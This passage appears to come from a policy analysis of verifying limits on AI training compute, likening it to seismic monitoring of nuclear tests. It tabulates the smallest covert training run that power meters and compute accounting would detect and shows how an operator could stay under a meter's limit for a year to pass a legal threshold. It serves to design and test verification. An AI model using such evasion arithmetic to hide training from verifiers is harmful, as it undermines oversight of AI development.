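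A figure of this kind relates the instruments' performance to the act the treaty forbids. It also shows the effect of concealment. An explosion in a large underground cavity can produce a signal up to about 70 times weaker, so analysts give separate thresholds for muffled and ordinary tests.

The matching figure for an AI monitor would be the smallest covert training run, measured in operations, that the monitor has a 90% chance of detecting within a stated time. That figure would need to come with the number of false alarms a year and the class of disguise. The examples below cover 90 days at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a lawful load of 100 megawatts.

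| Monitor | Smallest run detected | Assumptions |
|---|---:|---|
| Site power meter | 3 × 10²⁵ | Lawful load known to within a factor of 1.05 |
| Site power meter | 6 × 10²⁴ | Lawful load known to within a factor of 1.01 |
| Compute accounting | 9 × 10²⁴ | 300 log samples; reruns expose every false record; inspectors tolerate a 2% gap in capacity |
| Chip classifier | No figure yet | Neither experiment measured how detection varies with the size of a run |

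All three figures are below New York's legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a power meter with r = 1.05 would not be enough for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. To meet the EU threshold, the verifier would have to know the lawful load to within about 1.6%. The results also depend on the stated time. At r = 1.05, an operator who stayed just below the power meter's limit for a year could complete about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds New York's threshold.

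Earthquakes and mine blasts give seismologists a steady supply of real events for checking their detection thresholds. Verifiers of AI training could use declared training runs of known size in the same way, testing whether their instruments would have revealed each run without the declaration. To measure how disguise affects detection, they would have to pay a skilled team to hide runs of various sizes in working data centres, without telling the people who read the instruments when or where.
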